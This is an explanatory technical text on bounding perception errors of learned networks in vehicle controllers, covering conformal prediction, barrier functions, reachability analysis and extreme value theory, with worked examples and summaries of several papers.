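Heavier-tailed models and overbounds replace the Gaussian tail with another assumed tail. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but it uses only the mean and variance of the errors, so its margins are too wide for a car in a lane. Conformal prediction also holds for any distribution, and its margins are much smaller because it uses the measured errors themselves. Control engineers also use worst-case bounds, which no error should exceed, and extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest measured errors.

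### Split conformal prediction

The method starts with a trained network and a calibration set, which is n held-out cases with known true values. For each case the designer computes a score, which is larger the further the true value lies on the dangerous side of the estimate. The standardised error is a good choice:

sᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ).

The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

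r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the permitted violation probability and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. For a new image, the controller then keeps the estimate within

ŷ ≤ b − q·σ.

The bound ŷ + q·σ is the Gaussian margin formula with q in place of the standard normal quantile. A new true value y is guaranteed to fall at or below this bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below q exactly when its rank is at most r, which has probability r/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − δ by the choice of r, and ties can only increase it.

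Suppose a lane network has nine calibration images, and the designer allows a violation probability of 1 in 5. Positive errors are towards the lane marking.

| Image | Error | Predicted standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0.05 m | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.04 m | 0.05 m | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.06 m | 0.05 m | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.01 m | 0.05 m | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 0.05 m | 0.6 |
| 6 | −0.10 m | 0.20 m | −0.5 |
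| 7 | 0.32 m | 0.20 m | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.2 |

The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 1.6. The margin is therefore 0.08 m when the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and 0.32 m when it predicts 0.20 m. If the designer used the raw errors as scores, the eighth smallest would be 0.32 m, and that margin would apply to every image. Both scores give the same guarantee, but the raw errors give a margin four times as large on the easy images.

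A predicted variance is therefore useful even if the errors are far from Gaussian. It only has to be larger on images where large errors are more likely. Its overall scale doesn't matter, because doubling every σ would halve the scores and leave the margin q·σ unchanged. If σ had no relation to the errors, the guarantee would still hold, but the margins would be larger than necessary.

### How many errors a small risk needs

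With nine calibration scores, the smallest risk the method can handle is 1 in 10, and q is then the largest score. For any smaller risk, the rank exceeds n and the method gives no finite bound. In general, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, so a 1-in-1,000 bound needs at least 999 scores, a 1-in-100,000 bound needs 99,999, and a 1-in-10-million bound needs almost 10 million.

With the minimum number of scores, the margin depends only on the largest one. Suppose the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, so the correct 1-in-1,000 margin is 0.46 m. For 95% of calibration sets, the conformal margin and its actual failure rate fall within the ranges in the table.

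| Calibration scores | Score used | Margin | Actual failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Largest | 0.34–1.00 m | 0.03–3.7 |
| 9,999 | 10th largest | 0.40–0.54 m | 0.5–1.7 |
| 99,999 | 100th largest | 0.44–0.48 m | 0.8–1.2 |

A Student-t model fitted to 1,000 errors gave a range of 0.37–0.56 m, so it is more precise than the conformal margin when the errors follow a Student-t distribution. The conformal margin remains valid even when they do not.

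The guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 999 scores, there is a 37% chance that the actual failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, but other sets give lower rates that bring the average down. By the 3/n rule, a designer who wants 95% confidence that a particular margin meets the 1 in 1,000 rate needs about 3,000 scores, all below that margin.

### Easy and hard conditions

The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. The network whose predicted variances are too large by day and too small at night has standardised errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 by day and 1.32 at night. With a large calibration set split evenly between the two conditions, the 1-in-1,000 value of q is about 3.8. The margin then almost never fails by day, but it fails about once in 500 images at night. This is better than the Gaussian margin's night-time rate of one in 100, but still twice the permitted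 rate.

The designer can calibrate day and night separately, which gives a q of about 1.5 by day and 4.1 at night. Each condition then needs its own 999 scores. The same approach works for any grouping that the vehicle can recognise while driving, such as rain or a range of distances, but smaller groups have less data for calibration. The designer cannot extend the approach to each individual image.

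### Whole runs as the unit

Consecutive video frames share most of their error, so they are not exchangeable with a frame from a new drive.

The remedy is to give each run a single score, such as its largest standardised error:

Sⱼ = largest value of (y − ŷ)/σ during run j.

If the runs are exchangeable, the rank formula gives a bound that holds for all errors in a new run at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer doesn't have to divide the risk among the images or know how errors within a run depend on one another.

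For a 10-minute drive with a total permitted risk of 1 in 1,000, the designer needs at least 999 drives, or about 167 hours of driving. Confirming the Gaussian margin for the same drive would take at least 72 million independent errors. The conformal guarantee is weaker than a confirmed failure rate because it averages over calibration sets, but reaching 95% confidence would still take only about 3,000 drives.

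The runs also have to come from the same conditions and the same controller as in service. But a new margin changes how the car drives, so the calibration runs no longer represent its future runs. The designer can solve this by fixing the margin, then collecting new runs with the final controller and checking how many exceed it.

### Conformal bounds inside a controller

A controller can use an error bound through a measurement-robust control barrier function, which Dean and colleagues introduced in 2020. An ordinary barrier function h restricts commands by the condition dh/dt ≥ −h, which requires the true state. The robust version evaluates everything at the estimated state and adds an allowance for an error of up to ε:

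dh/dt at the estimate ≥ −h at the estimate + ε·(L₁ + L₂·‖u‖).

Here u is the command, L₁ bounds how fast the terms that don't involve the command can change with the state, and L₂ bounds how fast the command's effect can change with the state. Larger commands need a larger allowance because their effects are more uncertain.

Suppose the controller directly sets a car's sideways speed, and h is the distance to the edge of the lane. Then L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0. If the estimated distance is 0.50 m and ε is 0.31 m, the car may approach the edge at no more than 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.50 m/s if the estimate were exact. For more complicated vehicles, the error can be so large that no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues note that designers then often let the controller violate the condition at a penalty, which weakens the guarantee.

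Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, obtain ε from conformal prediction. They cover the possible vehicle states with a grid, then take repeated noisy measurements and apply the rank formula at each grid point. They use the largest resulting bound, plus an allowance for states between grid points. The guarantee therefore holds at each state instead of on average over states, so it doesn't depend on where the controller steers the vehicle.

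The method was tested on a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car, in a corridor 1.5 m wide with a corner. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 LiDAR distances. The noise followed an exponential distribution and could only lengthen readings, so it was neither Gaussian nor zero-mean. With 12,500 calibration points and a target coverage of 75%, the error bound was 0.34, in a measure combining metres and radians. During operation, 75% of errors were below 0.32, so the bound held. Over 100 runs of 30 seconds, 93% were safe with the robust barrier function and 16% with an ordinary one.

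The 93% is an experimental result, and the guarantee for a whole run is far weaker. Yang and colleagues prove that a run with m control updates is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵐ. In this test the controller had to update each time the car could have moved 0.01 m, which at top speed means more than 4,000 updates in 30 seconds. With 1 − δ = 0.75, the bound is practically zero, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a complete run. Guaranteeing 99.9% safety for the run would require a risk of about 1 in 4 million per update, and therefore about 4 million measurements at every grid point. The car did much better than the bound because an error outside the assumed range seldom causes a collision by itself.

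The allowance between grid points depends on how fast the sensor readings and the network's output can change with the state. Yang and colleagues estimated these rates from samples, so the distribution-free bound contains another quantity that could be underestimated.

### Bounds that depend on the state

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use whole runs and keep the controller fixed, because they want to prove which states a system can reach rather than change how it drives. They divide the possible states into M regions and record the largest error in each region during each run. Each region's conformal bound may fail with probability at most δ/M, so by the union bound all the bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. Verification software then computes every state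 the system could reach with errors inside those bounds.

They test on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from an image. They collected 4,000 runs and used 2,000 for testing, 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the bounds. They chose the regions on separate runs because choosing them to minimize errors on the runs that set the bounds would bias the bounds. With seven regions and a total risk of 5%, each regional bound is the tenth largest of 1,500 scores.

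The table gives the widest range of positions the car could occupy at any of 90 time steps, on a track 1.8 units long.

| Error bounds | Widest reachable range | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A different bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

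Allowing the bound to vary with the state gave a reachable range about half as wide as that of the best time-based method, but took five times as long to compute. The width also depended on the choice of regions. Five regions of equal size gave a range of 0.520, wider than the 0.230 from four equal ones.

Waite and colleagues trained the network on images with altered contrast but added blur to the calibration and test images. The guarantee covers the blurred images because calibration and testing used the same blur. If only the test images had been blurred, the guarantee would not have applied.

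The test simplifies the problem by giving the controller the car's true velocity. The bounds also depend on the true position, which a controller doesn't have while driving, so they suit analysis before deployment. A score based on σ, by contrast, gives a margin that the controller can compute from each image.

### Error bounds near the training data

Worst-case methods prove safety for every error up to a limit, with no permitted probability of violation, regardless of how the errors are distributed or depend on one another. The proof holds only if the actual errors stay within that limit, and for a learned network the limit has to come from data.

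Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, consider it clear that perception errors will not be Gaussian, and bound them by distance from the training data instead. Suppose the error at every training state is at most R₀ and changes by at most S for each unit of distance from the nearest one. Then the error at a state x satisfies

|e(x)| ≤ R₀ + S·(distance from x to the nearest training state).

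This bound is useful only if the vehicle stays near the training states, and perception errors can drive it away from them. Let D be the vehicle's distance from the training states without any perception error, and let G be the most that the controller can multiply a perception error into a change of position. If E is the largest error, the vehicle stays within D + G·E of the training states. Substituting this into the bound and solving for E gives

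E ≤ (R₀ + S·D) / (1 − S·G), provided that S·G is below 1.

(The paper omits the factor S in front of D, although its proof leads to the version with S.) The bound on how the error changes with distance must also hold at every distance the vehicle can reach.

For a car with R₀ = 0.02 m, S = 0.2 and D = 0.30 m, the error never exceeds 0.08/0.6 = 0.13 m if G is 2. The limit rises to 0.40 m if G is 4, and there is no limit if G is 5, because each error can push the car to a place where the next error is at least as large. A controller that reacts less to its camera therefore has smaller perception errors. Dean and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with two ways of estimating position from dashboard images. Their robust controllers kept the car near the training route over 200 runs, while standard controllers drove it away from the route until perception failed.

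The designer estimates S by sampling states around each training state, taking the steepest change in error, and adding a margin for the gaps between samples. That margin depends on how smooth the error is, which is also unknown. If a small sideways movement makes a network switch from a lane marking to a tar seam 0.80 m away, S is very large, and sparse sampling can miss the switch. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the quantity needed is a worst case, and that bootstrapping does not generally estimate a maximum reliably.

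Measurement-robust barrier functions have the same weakness when ε is meant to cover every error. In the 2020 paper, Dean and colleagues assume that the error at each state is at most

L·γ + c/√N,

where N is the number of training states within a distance γ. The first term allows for the difference between the new state and its neighbours, and the second for noise in the training labels, which averages out as N grows. They use the formula to decide where to collect more data. But they derive it only for a simple averaging method, and the derivation gives a high probability at one fixed input, not certainty at all inputs.

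They also simulated a Segway and estimated its tilt and position from camera images with kernel ridge regression, which bases each estimate on how similar the image is to the training images. They assumed the error would never exceed 0.2. The Segway left its safe range with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the robust one, even though the largest error was 0.201. This shows that an assumed limit can easily be wrong, even in a simulation with 800 labelled images. *ATOM-CBF* used the same kind of barrier function with a limit that grows on unfamiliar inputs, and its limits were wrong far more often.

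### VISION-SLS

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans a path and a feedback controller together, so that the vehicle satisfies its constraints for every error within a bound. A network pretrained on general images reduces each camera image to a few numbers related to the vehicle's state. The error bound on these numbers is a polynomial function of the state and is larger where the camera's view is poor, so the planner can choose a longer path with a better view. In a simulated car park with an obstruction across the middle of an overhead camera's view, the planned path avoided the obstructed area.

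The polynomial comes from a fit to measured errors. The fit makes the bound as low as possible and penalizes errors that exceed it, but still allows some to do so. Leeman and colleagues checked the bound for the car park at 500 random states.

| Calibration points | Errors inside the bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 100 | 92.2% |
| 250 | 97.4% |
| 500 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 99% |

The planner treats the bound as absolute, but about 1 error in 100 exceeded it even with 1,500 points. If errors at successive steps were independent, about a quarter of the 30-step runs would contain at least one such error. In the car park, 1.6% of 750 runs violated a constraint, so most of these errors probably caused no violation. A controller that planned as if its observations were perfect violated constraints in 6.5% of runs. Leeman and colleagues say the bound is most reliable near the calibration data, and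 mention conformal prediction and extreme value theory as alternatives with statistical guarantees.

On the F1/10 task, *VISION-SLS* was safe in 100% of runs, compared with the 93% that Yang and colleagues had published for their method, which was not rerun for the comparison. Leeman and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning the path and the controller together, but they also fitted a new error bound, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. All three runs with a real robot in an office were also safe, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

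### Reachability with uncertain estimates

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) checks an existing controller rather than designing a new one. It treats the perception error as an opponent that may choose any value inside a box at every moment. The software works backwards from the unsafe states to find every starting state from which the opponent could force a failure within a set time. A vehicle that starts anywhere else is safe for that time as long as its errors stay in the box.

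This analysis covers biased and persistent errors, which simulation with random errors can miss. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover among obstacles, running 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state. These simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

Their other example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing camera. They set the size of the error box using errors measured on a test set of simulated images. With a box that covered 99.68% of these errors, the aircraft was safe from its starting position. With a box that covered 99.7%, it was not safe, although other settings of the controller's two gains were.

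The 99.68% is the share of test errors that fell inside the box, not the probability of a safe run. If one independent error occurred per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error outside the box, which the analysis doesn't cover. Most of those runs would still end safely, because real errors do not take the most harmful value at every moment. To get a probability for the whole run, a designer could set the box by conformal prediction with one score per run, as Waite and colleagues do. The size of the rover's box is based on an assumption that its position error grows by 0.1 m for each second the headlights are off. The safety result depends on whether that rate is right, which someone would have to measure.

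### Extreme value theory

Conformal prediction cannot set a finite bound for a risk smaller than about 1 in n. Extreme value theory can, because it assumes a form for the tail. For most common continuous distributions, the errors above a high enough threshold v approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(error > v + t, given that error > v) ≈ (1 + ξt/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the weight of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the distance, as a Student-t tail does. When ξ is zero, it falls exponentially, and when ξ is negative, the errors have a maximum size. The designer fits β and ξ to the errors above the threshold and ignores the rest, so ordinary errors cannot distort the fit. If a share p of all errors exceeds the threshold, the margin for a risk δ is

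v + (β/ξ)·[(p/δ)^ξ − 1].

Suppose a designer has 10,000 independent errors, of which 100 exceed 0.25 m, and the fit gives β = 0.07 m and ξ = 0.1. With 100 errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.1 to 0.3. The table gives the margins for these values with β held fixed.

| Permitted violation probability | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.3 |
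|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.39 m | 0.43 m | 0.48 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.60 m | 0.95 m | 1.87 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.73 m | 1.76 m | 7.40 m |

The value of ξ hardly matters at 1 in 1,000, where the designer has about ten errors beyond the margin. At 1 in 10 million, the margin could be anything from 0.73 m, which fits in the lane, to 7.40 m. A designer should therefore report this range as well as the margin from the best fit.

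The extrapolation also assumes that whatever causes the largest errors already appears in the data. If a network confuses two lane markings once in a million images, a sample of 10,000 errors will almost certainly include no such case, so the fitted tail will not account for it. Persistent errors are also a problem, because one bad stretch of road can supply dozens of the largest errors. The usual remedy is to keep only the largest error from each cluster, which leaves fewer errors to fit.

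*Quantifying Estimation Errors in Robust Vision-Based Control* (Majal, 2025), a University of Wisconsin–Madison thesis, applies the theory first to a Kalman filter and then to a deep network for visual-inertial odometry, which estimates a vehicle's movement from a camera and motion sensors. In simulations, no error on unseen data exceeded the resulting bounds, and Majal used these bounds in simulated robust controllers. Testing on unseen data can reveal a bound that is much too small, but it cannot confirm the theory's estimate of the tail beyond the data.
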